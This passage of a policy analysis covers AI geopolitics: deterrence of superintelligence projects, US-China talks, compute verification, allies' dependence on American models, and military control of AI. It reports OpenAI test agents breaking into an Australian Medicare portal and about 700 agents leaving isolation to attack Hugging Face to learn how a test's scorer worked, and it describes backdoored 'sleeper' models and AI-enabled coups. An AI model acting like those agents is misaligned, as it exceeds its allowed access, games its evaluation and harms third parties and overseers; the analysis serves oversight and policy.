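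False alarms could be very common even with good intelligence. Suppose that one in 50 large Chinese computing projects is a real bid for superintelligence, and that American analysts recognise 90% of the real bids but wrongly flag 10% of the harmless projects. Out of every 50 projects, they would flag an average of 0.9 real bids and 4.9 harmless ones, so fewer than one alarm in six would be correct. Better intelligence would improve the ratio, but a mistaken attack on a data centre that runs hospital software could start the conflict that MAIM is supposed to prevent.

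Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race for superintelligence, with or without MAIM, and that inspections would help. This is a fair defence of their advice, but it supports their prediction less well, because a state that can't tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one may attack the wrong target or do nothing.

### Red lines

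Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang mainly want to deter "intelligence recursion", their name for recursive self-improvement. The term doesn't cover AI that only helps human researchers. The definition is clear, but an outsider could hardly tell when a company had met it. Even METR, with Anthropic's cooperation, could only estimate how much AI was speeding up research there, and a foreign intelligence agency would usually have much less information.

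David Abecassis, another critic, thinks recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months to years. They suggest that if Abecassis is right, states could agree on an earlier line with a wider margin of safety.

They also argue that deterrence can work without an exact line. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the US power grid. But everyone would notice a national blackout, so an attacker that stays well away from a vague line can be confident that its enemy will see its restraint. A company that keeps people involved in its AI research can't be confident of that, because its data centre looks the same from outside whether or not people are involved.

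### Escalation

Rehman and his colleagues also doubt that either country could carry out the larger threats. According to Mazarr, they argued that neither could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. An attacker might need to hit far fewer while one company was training one model in a handful of places, but could need to hit even more once copies were running in ordinary data centres around the country.

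RAND was most concerned that both sides would watch each other with near-paranoid intensity and end up in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja respond that trying to dominate the world is the aggressive act, so sabotaging the attempt is self-defence, but a state whose data centre had been attacked would be unlikely to agree.

In September 2025, proponents of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) compared it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison is less reassuring now, because the United States was at war with Iran five months later. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Sabotage can also push a programme into hiding. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein started a much larger secret effort.

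Covert interference with a training run seems the most credible part of MAIM, because states already hack each other constantly and a government could deny involvement. An open attack on a nuclear power's data centres would carry much the same risks as starting a war.

Mazarr suggests almost the reverse of MAIM. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, improve their intelligence, avoid falling far behind, and above all make their societies and data centres harder to damage. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also want to deter conflict by making the American AI industry more resilient, so that a rival gains less from attacking it.

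The two approaches give opposite advice about protecting data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors fear that protection will look like preparation for a bid for dominance, while Mazarr thinks vulnerability invites attack. Which advice is better depends mainly on how superintelligence arrives. If it comes in a sudden jump, a leader with well-protected data centres could achieve dominance before anyone could stop it. If it comes gradually, the rival has little to gain from a desperate attack, and protection mostly eases tensions. So far, progress looks more gradual, but people who expect a runaway loop would say that it must look gradual until the loop begins.

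### What would make an agreement attractive

A RAND study describes the race to AGI as a possible prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. In that case, a promise to slow down is useless unless someone can enforce it.

If both governments think that a hurried project could escape human control, each might prefer to hold back as long as the other does, and would race only out of fear that the other was cheating. The two sides would still need inspections, but mainly to reassure each other. Brundage argues that neither country wants the other to lose control of its AI, and that neither wants terrorists or smaller states to steal the best models.

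### The US–Chinese dialogue and incident channel

CNAS reports that Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. American officials announced plans for an incident line shortly before the two leaders met again in Washington that September, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026).

On 25 September the White House said that the United States and China had established a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) quotes Trump as saying before the summit that superintelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is". The White House said the two countries had also agreed on a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents,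 but it gave no starting date and did not say which incidents the channel would cover or what each side would disclose.

VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* gives some likely reasons for using the channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks one trigger would be an AI agent that breaks into computers in either country. The attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face in the summer is a precedent, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

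If an American company's AI agent got into a Chinese electricity network by mistake, Beijing would see an attack from American computers and have to decide whether the US military was behind it. Washington could call to explain what happened and help Chinese engineers block the agent, but only if the company had noticed the intrusion and told the US government. Triolo says that both countries would need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, an agreed threshold for passing the news on to each other, and probably some technical staff to do it.

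Rival states can talk during a crisis only if both are willing. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and China declined.

On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported Bessent as saying that work on the dialogue had begun. He expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command". The next day, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described the channel as still under development. Trump and Xi reached their understanding on human involvement in military decisions a week later, in Shenzhen. It is unclear whether officials also held the separate session that the White House had promised by November.

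Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results may be close to the most the relationship can bear, VOA reports. China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes it reluctant to accept limits. An incident channel, which imposes no limits, could stop an accident from turning into a war. But it does not address the commitment problem, because neither state has promised to slow down or to show the other what it is building.

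### What inspectors could check

A limit on AI development would need inspectors, and they would probably start with chips. A few companies in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands make most of the equipment and chips that frontier training needs, and large data centres use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, therefore thinks governments could learn where most advanced chips are. Tracking them will get harder if China builds a separate supply chain, and companies can already disguise who is using a data centre in another country.

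The chips' location doesn't show what they are being used for. Brundage suggests accounting for each data centre's computing power and reducing the unexplained part, which he calls "dark compute", to an acceptable level. This is possible because a chip can do only a limited number of calculations per second.

For example, 100,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and run at 40% of that speed, will complete about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. If the owner's records account for 90% of this, about 3 × 10²⁵ operations are missing. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at around 2 × 10²⁵. The owner could therefore have secretly trained a model like GPT-4, though probably not a 2026 frontier model from scratch. But better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed to train a given model, so a gap that is acceptable this year may be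 too large next year.

Inspectors would also have to check that the records are true. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights they are working on. The developer would keep a record of its training run, and inspectors could repeat small parts of the run to see whether the fingerprints matched. They could do this without examining the whole model, but the chips would need suitable hardware or software and some protection against tampering.

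Algorithms are much harder to verify because satellites cannot count them. Brundage doubts that signals visible from outside a data centre could show whether its work is civilian or military, but he thinks special hardware and software together might eventually help. He considers it infeasible to police every small AI system, so an agreement would have to concentrate on the frontier. The penalties he lists for a state that breaks the rules include lost access to chips, tariffs and the threat of military action. Threatening military action would bring back much of MAIM, though with inspectors to reduce false alarms.

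Negotiators would need time as well as technology. American and Soviet diplomats started talks on medium-range missiles in 1981 and signed a treaty in 1987. American inspectors then spent years at the gates of a missile factory in Votkinsk, checking what came out. They could identify missiles by their size, but a model's weights fit on a few hard drives, so AI inspectors would do better to monitor training than the finished product. If superintelligence is only a year or two away, a treaty that took six years to negotiate would come too late, and governments would have to begin with simple measures such as advance notice of large training runs.

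### The UN and other talks on military AI

Most multilateral talks concern how armed forces use AI, not how powerful it may become. The UN discussions in Geneva on autonomous weapons began in 2014 and again produced no binding rules this November. Any country there can block a decision. No state has a veto in the General Assembly, but its resolutions aren't binding. In December 2024 it voted 166 to 3 for further consultations on autonomous weapons, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against.

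A separate series of summits on responsible military AI covers a wider range of uses, including software that advises commanders. The United States and China both supported the closing statement at The Hague in 2023. In Seoul in 2024, the United States endorsed the final document but China did not. Neither country signed the declaration in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, which only 35 of the 85 countries present supported.

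The United States also wrote a political declaration on military AI in 2023. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. The endorsing states pledge to test their systems, train the people who use them and keep commanders responsible. The declaration has no inspectors and does not limit the training of AI models.

Countries that lack frontier models have good reason to continue these talks, since other states may one day use the systems against them. But they can't negotiate a limit on superintelligence without the two states that might build it. Chemical arms control is one precedent for starting with the largest powers. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1990 to stop producing chemical weapons and to destroy most of their stocks, and a global ban with international inspectors opened for signature in 1993.

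## What allies and other states could obtain or refuse

Most countries have no frontier model of their own that a treaty could limit. They rent access to one, usually from an American company. If the American lead grew, that access would become more valuable and losing it would do more harm.

Here, a state counts as dependent on a foreign model if another government can withdraw the model, degrade it or monitor how the state uses it. That government could degrade the model by ordering the developer to give foreigners a weaker version, and a customer might take weeks to notice. Monitoring is possible because a developer can log requests in its own cloud. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company kept customers' data from its Fable 5 model for 30 days to catch misuse. US law can oblige American companies to hand over data even when they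 store it abroad.

A country cut off by a foreign supplier can keep using the weapons it bought for longer than it can keep using an AI model in someone else's cloud, because it has no copy of the model. Iran flew American F-14 fighters for more than forty years after Washington stopped supplying parts in 1979, partly by stripping some aircraft to repair others.

### The cut-off of June 2026

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive covering its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive barred all foreign nationals from using them, including Anthropic's foreign employees, and made no exception for allies. To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. The programmer Simon Willison, who had a script checking whether Fable still responded, recorded losing access at 9:59 p.m., less than five hours after the order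 (Willison 2026).

Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It thought the flaws this method exposed were minor and that other public models could find them too. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, described the cut-off as something that "can happen with over-reliance", and the French presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau warned that a dependent nation could be "unplugged overnight", according to Grenada Chronicle.

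IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* argues that the cut-off was probably not aimed at Europe, since Americans lost the models too. It suggests that officials wanted to stop a model they thought unsafe, and export control was the only legal tool they had. That seems the likelier explanation, but an accidental cut-off would stop a hospital's software just as quickly as a hostile one. The next order could also shut out foreigners alone if the developer had controls on its users' nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they need such controls.

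The practical damage was small. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's comparable GPT-5.5 was still available and that European public services did not yet rely much on American models. It predicted that Washington would relent, partly because a lasting ban on foreign staff would have crippled Anthropic's research. The first exception, for some American companies, came on 26 June, according to a headline listed in the OECD incident monitor's entry *US Government Restricts Release of Advanced AI Models Over Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026).

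### What Washington can offer or withhold

The United States restricted chips before it restricted models. The Biden administration's "AI Diffusion Rule" sorted countries into tiers, with most of western Europe in the first and much of eastern Europe in the second, so members of the same alliance had different rights to buy chips. The Trump administration scrapped the rule in May 2025. Cloud services give the United States another means of pressure, because a government that rents computing from an American firm can lose access to its own software as well as to the model.

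Early access to cyber tools is a subtler inducement. Before releasing Mythos more widely, Anthropic shared it through Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations use it to look for flaws in their software. The first participants were all American, which annoyed foreign diplomats, according to Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*. The EU got Mythos about two months later.

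Two months may be a long time in this field. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, says the time between someone finding a flaw and someone exploiting it has shrunk from about two and a half years to about ten hours, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. But when an American bank finds a flaw in a common web browser, the repair protects German banks too. The delay matters most for software used only by the country that has to wait, such as its railway control system.

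Allies have since gained more access. In May 2026 OpenAI gave Deutsche Telekom and the Spanish bank BBVA access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for finding and fixing security flaws, as Devdiscourse's *OpenAI Expands Cyber Defence with European Partnerships* (2026) reports. On 8 July OpenAI said it had set up "Trusted Access for Cyber" partnerships in the past month with Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, France, Germany, Poland and the Netherlands, and with EU bodies including ENISA, the union's cybersecurity agency. It also described a separate, growing partnership with Britain. Several of these governments were accepting more American help in roughly the same weeks that their politicians were calling for independence from it.

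OpenAI's announcement gave no terms, so it is unclear whether a partner would get any notice before losing access. These arrangements are also with a company, and Anthropic's experience in June suggests that a company would not keep its promise if its government ordered otherwise.

In May the Australian government told its agencies that they "do not need access to the most advanced frontier AI models to stay protected" and should first fix long-neglected security basics, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. This is sensible advice for an agency that is behind on software updates, but it doesn't help much against flaws that nobody has found yet.

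### The argument about vassalage

Four months before the cut-off, Winter-Levy and Leicht (2026) had argued in *The AI Divide*, a Foreign Affairs essay, that most of the world was heading for "technological vassalage". They focused mainly on "middle powers" such as France, India and Britain, which have capable governments and plenty of money but not enough capital, energy or computing power to build frontier models alone.

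Their argument starts with the United States and China, which employ 70% of the top machine-learning researchers and, they say, have 90% of the world's computing power (other estimates are nearer 80%). Computing power produces better models, which attract customers, whose money buys more computing power. A country outside this loop falls further behind each year, whereas latecomers to earlier technologies could catch up gradually. It depends on Washington or Beijing for access to frontier AI, has little to bargain with, and suffers AI-assisted crime and job losses whether or not it shares the benefits.

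The June cut-off supports the point about access. In December 2025, the United States also reportedly suspended a technology deal with Britain in a dispute over food safety standards, even though Britain has tied itself more closely to the American AI industry than most countries have.

Their claim that AI capabilities "cannot be stockpiled" is less convincing. It holds for a model available only through a company's interface, but a government can download an open-weight model and run it for as long as its chips last. If the length of task that frontier models can handle kept doubling every four months, new models would handle tasks eight times as long within a year. Relying on the old copy would then be dangerous in a contest between hackers, but it would still translate documents as well as it did when it was downloaded.

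Winter-Levy and Leicht accept that a cut-off would do limited harm today, and that much depends on how much worse the second-best model is. Vassalage is therefore a poor description of 2026, but a plausible forecast if the gap between the best and second-best models widens and essential services depend on the best ones.

### Ways out and what they cost

France and Canada have their own model developers, Mistral and Cohere, and France's armed forces chose Mistral partly to avoid a foreign veto. By Brookings' count, 46 countries are putting public money into about 135 "sovereign AI" projects. Most can't be meant to reach the frontier. Meta plans to invest $125 billion this year, more than Germany's defence budget, yet AI Frontiers notes that Meta's models still trail those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Winter-Levy and Leicht think a middle power might stay about a year behind the frontier by efficiently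 imitating leading models, for as long as imitation works. An underfunded project could leave a country paying every year for a model that few businesses want.

**Open-weight models** cost much less because someone else has paid for the training, but they leave a country perhaps six to nine months behind the frontier, or more in hacking. The user still needs chips, electricity and engineers. The best ones are mostly Chinese, so an American ally would have to test them for hidden faults and accept that Beijing could stop future releases. Open weights are still the best available protection against a sudden cut-off, because Beijing couldn't withdraw models it had already allowed out.

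**Pooled computing.** AI Frontiers suggests that several governments buy computing infrastructure together, as Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain did with the Eurofighter. That precedent suggests joint buying could be slow, since the countries signed the development contract in 1988 and the aircraft entered service in 2003. Computing power is also expensive. Anthropic agreed in May to pay $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, for capacity at xAI's Colossus data centre, which meets only part of one developer's needs. The EU has scaled down its plans for AI "gigafactories", and high energy costs and slow planning are delaying construction.

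Anthropic's bill also shows how badly American developers need computing power. If Europe had spare data centres, it could rent them to those developers and give the United States a reason not to offend it, without training a frontier model. If that worked, Europe would have no lag, because it would be using American models. It would still depend on them, but it could withhold computing power in return.

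Governments could also pool their purchasing. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* proposes binding agreements under which Europe, Japan, South Korea and others buy from each other's AI companies. That would give those companies steady revenue, though public agencies would sometimes have to accept a worse product than the American one.

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used to make every advanced chip. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan control other essential parts of the chip supply chain. In principle, this control gives these countries the strongest position any middle power has, and it has few drawbacks for them unless they have to use it.

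Using supply-chain control against the United States would be slow and painful for an ally. If the Dutch government stopped ASML from serving American customers, those customers' existing machines would go on making chips until they needed parts or servicing, and data centres would go on running the chips they already had. Washington, by contrast, can withdraw a model in an evening. It could also retaliate against ASML, which makes the light source for these machines in California. Taiwan can hardly threaten the country it relies on for its defence. Supply-chain control is therefore more useful for giving the United States a reason to keep an ally content over many years than for responding to a sudden cut-off.

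Countries outside American alliances are freer to bargain with both suppliers. Malaysia seeks AI investment from both, and Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire* (2026) describes Brazil, Mexico, India and South Africa as building their own data infrastructure and local-language models to avoid depending on either. Such bargaining keeps prices down while both suppliers want customers, but it could fail if the world splits into blocs. Leicht also warns in *The Awareness Gap* that countries in urgent need accept ruinous terms, as some did for Chinese roads and ports under the Belt and Road programme.

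Armed forces that used their own country's model would still depend on some foreign suppliers. Tech Policy Press' *What middle powers risk when AI goes to war* includes the satellite companies Starlink and Planet Labs in the same chain of dependence. An army that runs Mistral on French servers may still need satellite images from a foreign company for the model to analyze.

### The Australian Medicare incident

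Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, OpenAI was testing an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

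OpenAI took 84 days to tell the Australian government about the breach, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026). For the first 54 days, OpenAI didn't know about the breach, which it discovered on 11 August while reviewing old test runs. It attributed the other 30 to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. It then reported the breach by emailing a public inbox for security tips. Deputy prime minister Richard Marles had met Sam Altman about a week earlier, before anyone had formally told the government.

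The Australian government was slow too. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that government staff opened the email almost 36 hours later and that the prime minister's office did not hear for nine days. No one in the government had noticed the break-in before OpenAI reported it.

Australia's experience is hard to reconcile with the idea that closeness to the leading state makes a country safer. Australia is one of Washington's closest allies and had set up its cyber partnership with OpenAI within a few weeks of the breach, but neither relationship led to a phone call. A domestic model would not have helped either, because the agent could attack the government website whether or not the site's operators were OpenAI customers. The incident fits Winter-Levy and Leicht's point about access less well than their point that middle powers suffer AI's harms whatever they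 buy.

On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of an official review, whose findings remain unpublished. One is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach*, 2026). Another option is a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI system. Head Topics reports that the agent broke no current law and that police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The government also plans a regulator that could test models and fine developers, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations create no new duty by themselves.

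A strict deadline could have removed most of the 30 days after discovery. It would have done less to shorten the 54 days before discovery, unless it came with a duty to monitor agents during tests. Australia could enforce the deadline against a foreign company mainly by refusing it government contracts and access to the Australian market. A large developer could do without Australian customers, but a common rule across Australia, Japan, Canada and the EU would be much harder to ignore. OpenAI has given these governments an opportunity to set such a rule by acknowledging that the industry does "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting such behaviour, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*.

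### When a lead would reassure allies

An American lead should reassure an ally that fears a third country more than it fears the United States. Japan, South Korea and Poland all have threatening neighbours and rely on American forces, so better American weapons and intelligence protect them too. But the United States has put pressure on Denmark over Greenland, so a Danish officer would have an obvious reason not to use an American AI model to plan the island's defence.

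For most allies, paying for a backup to American AI resembles buying insurance. Suppose that losing access for a year would cost an ally $50 billion, and that a backup built on open-weight models costs $2 billion a year and would prevent 80% of the loss, or $40 billion. The backup is worth having if the chance of a cut-off is above 5% a year (2 ÷ 40). If the American lead widens until the backup would prevent only 20% of the loss, or $10 billion, the chance has to exceed 20% (2 ÷ 10).

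A moderate lead therefore gives allies more reason to hedge than an enormous one, if the risk and cost of a cut-off stay the same. With an enormous lead, allies may stop hedging because no substitute is worth paying for, and Washington could mistake that for trust. Allies have more reason to hedge if they become more dependent, which raises the $50 billion cost of a cut-off, or if a threat makes a cut-off seem more likely.

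Kritik Bakis expects a lone American lead in superintelligence to make many countries uneasy, and recommends extending secure access to allies. Winter-Levy and Leicht want Washington to stop using access as leverage in other disputes. Both would help, but allies have to believe that the next president will keep these commitments. Copies of the best models in allied data centres would reassure allies more, because Washington couldn't switch them off as easily. The copies would also give spies more places to steal the weights, so a government that believes its lead is decisive will be reluctant to allow them.

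## Who controls the models inside the leading state

A government that keeps its best models at home still has to control them. This can mean that the government controls the company that builds the models, that someone controls what the models do, or that someone can stop the officials who give the orders. A state can manage one of these without the others. If the Pentagon bought OpenAI, for example, OpenAI's agents might still break into a website that nobody had told them to attack. Even if the agents became perfectly obedient, an official could order them to spy on the opposition.

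### Contract, regulation, partnership and ownership

A contract gives the government only what the company has agreed to sell. Either side can walk away, although the government can penalize a company that does, as it did Anthropic. The government's power to compel a company to deliver remains untested.

Regulation would cover every developer, including those that sell nothing to the government, but the federal government has mostly avoided it. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, sets up a voluntary review of new models and rules out mandatory licensing, so the government has to rely on incentives, according to the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The same day, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposed a federal framework that included evaluations of severe risks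 and third-party audits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the proposal lists obligations that must be met in sequence without stating their prerequisites, such as an agreed passing score before an auditor can fail a model.

In a partnership, the company shares knowledge and the government offers access, data or business in return. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements, which include briefings and joint exercises, are partly partnerships. Officials learn about a new model early, but they gain no authority to stop it.

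Ownership would give the government the most control over the models, and the Pentagon wants to own more of the hardware. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports a request for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, while the Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* puts the sum at nearly $30 billion. Congress may never approve much of this money. The $46 billion is part of a $350 billion package for which the House's budget plan allows at most $60 billion, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Owning a data centre lets the government decide who can switch a model off, but a private company would still have trained the model. Nuclear weapons design already works in a similar way, with the government owning the Los Alamos laboratory and a contractor running it and employing the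 scientists.

The more completely a government controls an AI company, the fewer outsiders can refuse its officials. Anthropic could refuse in February because it was private and had other customers. Pentagon-appointed managers would probably have agreed or lost their jobs.

Chinese officials have more power over companies they don't own than American officials do. A state-backed fund holds 1% of one of ByteDance's main subsidiaries and appoints one of its directors, and a 2017 law requires every organisation to assist intelligence work. A Chinese developer that objected to a military order also couldn't challenge it in a court as independent as Judge Lin's.

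### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six companies. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed for their firms, and Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes much of the text, in which each company promises four layers of checks:

1. controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking systems in unintended ways;
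2. an internal team that makes sure those controls work;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
4. a committee of independent directors that receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

The promises are voluntary, though the signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law later. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as companies pressing ahead, projecting optimism and policing themselves. Business Standard notes in *US AI accord* that the Accord neither creates a common auditor nor prescribes a single way of testing. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor. The company also decides what its controls should do, and the auditor will assess whether they are "operating as intended".

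The Accord is a reasonable start for commercial products, but it fits military ones badly. Of the eight companies with agreements for the Pentagon's classified networks, only xAI (through SpaceX), OpenAI, Google and Nvidia signed it. Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and Reflection did not. The Accord's four layers apply only to companies, not to the Pentagon. If a model misbehaved on a classified network, the directors on the company's committee could read the full report only if they had security clearances.

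### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the federal government's work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. He leads it with Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, the Pentagon's Emil Michael and the government's personnel chief, Scott Kupor, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, Carter (2026) reports in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. The force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

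The Force has 120 days to examine the risks and opportunities and recommend a role for the federal government, so its report is due around 1 February 2027. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) adds that it will study how companies report AI break-ins and how the government could respond better with its existing powers. Clayton must also draw up plans for "responding to SI-enabled threats" (quoted in Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*). None of these tasks comes with the power to license, inspect or halt a model.

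On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force to work with Clayton. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that the task force will pursue foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters who compromise American AI.

Both bodies deal mostly with threats from outside the government. That is a sensible job, since someone has to coordinate the response when a foreign spy steals a model's weights or an American agent attacks a hospital. But their leaders all belong to the administration, and Michael would be examining the risks of systems he is deploying himself. The Force also seems unlikely to recommend much that would slow the military down, since Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high".

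### Agents that did something else

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. Between 11 and 13 July, some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company with no part in the test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably carried it out.

METR investigated and published its findings on 26 August. About 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the attack's main purpose was to find out how the test's scoring program worked, and that stealing the answers was secondary.

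The incident doesn't show that a model on a military network will act against its owners. These agents had a hacking task and hacking tools, while most soldiers use ChatGPT for things like travel forms. A classified network also has no ordinary route to a company on the public internet. METR found an oddly determined effort to understand a score, but no attempt to gain power.

Even so, the incident has some lessons for the Pentagon. OpenAI's engineers wrongly believed they had separated the agents from each other, so a military should run its own tests of that separation. The victim also announced the attack before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. On a classified network, the victim could be another military system and the developer's ordinary staff would see nothing, so the Pentagon would need its own people reading the logs. Cutting a network off from the internet also would not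 stop agents from pursuing a high score. If a headquarters judged an agent by how many target files it completed each hour, the agent might complete them without checking for hospitals.

Congress has already created a Pentagon committee on advanced AI, including AGI, through a section of last year's defence law, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*. The committee's work covers ways to override AI through "technical, policy, or other operational controls". It must meet at least every three months, and the deputy secretary of defense must submit a report by 31 January 2027, about when the Super Intelligence Force should finish its own report.

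Suppose the engineers succeed, and military agents reliably do what their commander wants. Everything then depends on the commander.

### Power without the cooperation of soldiers

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought argue that AI could enable coups even in established democracies. Seizing power by force has always required the cooperation of many people. Soldiers have to surround the parliament, police have to make arrests and officials have to keep the electricity on, and any of them can refuse. If AI can do enough of this work and always obeys, a small group could seize power without them.

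South Korea came close to testing the human safeguard in December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The special forces commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag the lawmakers out and that he had not passed the order on. Within three hours of the declaration, lawmakers met and voted 190 to 0 to end martial law.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways in which AI could remove that safeguard. A head of state could openly replace people with AI that is loyal to the office or to the person who holds it. Someone could give a model a secret loyalty, so that it behaves normally for years and then acts on that loyalty. A few people could keep the best model to themselves and use it for planning, hacking or designing weapons while everyone else has weaker models.

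Researchers have built simple versions of secret loyalty. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained models to write safe code when a prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Trump's June memorandum on national security AI is meant to prevent unauthorised changes to government systems, according to Leodex's *Trump signs executive order to accelerate AI in military and intelligence*. This helps more against a rogue engineer than against an official with the authority to order the change.

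### Objections to the coup argument

AI could let a ruler control a population with fewer people, although no robot army could soon replace the about 1.3 million people on active duty in the US armed forces. In 1989 East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff, plus a larger number of informants, to watch 16 million people. A small office could do much of that work with a model that could read everyone's messages, and drones could reduce the number of soldiers who have to face a crowd.

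Another objection is that power in a democracy depends on more than force. A president who captured the Capitol would still face courts, state governments, businesses and 340 million people who might not accept his orders. That would make a sudden coup very hard. Davidson and his colleagues reply that a leader could also move gradually, appearing to act legally while replacing disloyal officials with AI. This slower route seems more plausible in the United States, and it would be harder to recognise.

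The government's opponents would have AI too, which might keep the balance of power if their models were good enough. Journalists with a public chatbot would be at a disadvantage against a government with an unreleased model that never refuses a request, much as a state six months behind would be against the leader.

Finally, human soldiers are an unreliable safeguard. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops into Beijing against protesters, and the army jailed him and sent his troops in under other officers. A model trained to refuse such orders might be harder to replace at short notice. But authoritarian rulers could respond to such disobedience by seeking forces that can't plot against them. Xi Jinping has dismissed a serving defence minister and a vice-chairman of the commission that runs China's armed forces, so he evidently doesn't take his generals' loyalty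 for granted.

A rough calculation shows that a coup is less likely to go ahead when it depends on more independent decisions. Suppose it needs 20 commanders, each with an 80% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, all 20 obey only about 1% of the time (0.8^20). If copies of one model run all 20 units, with the same 80% chance of obeying, they probably all make the same choice, and the coup goes ahead 80% of the time. If it needs three different models to obey, and they decide independently, it goes ahead 51% of the time (0.8^3).

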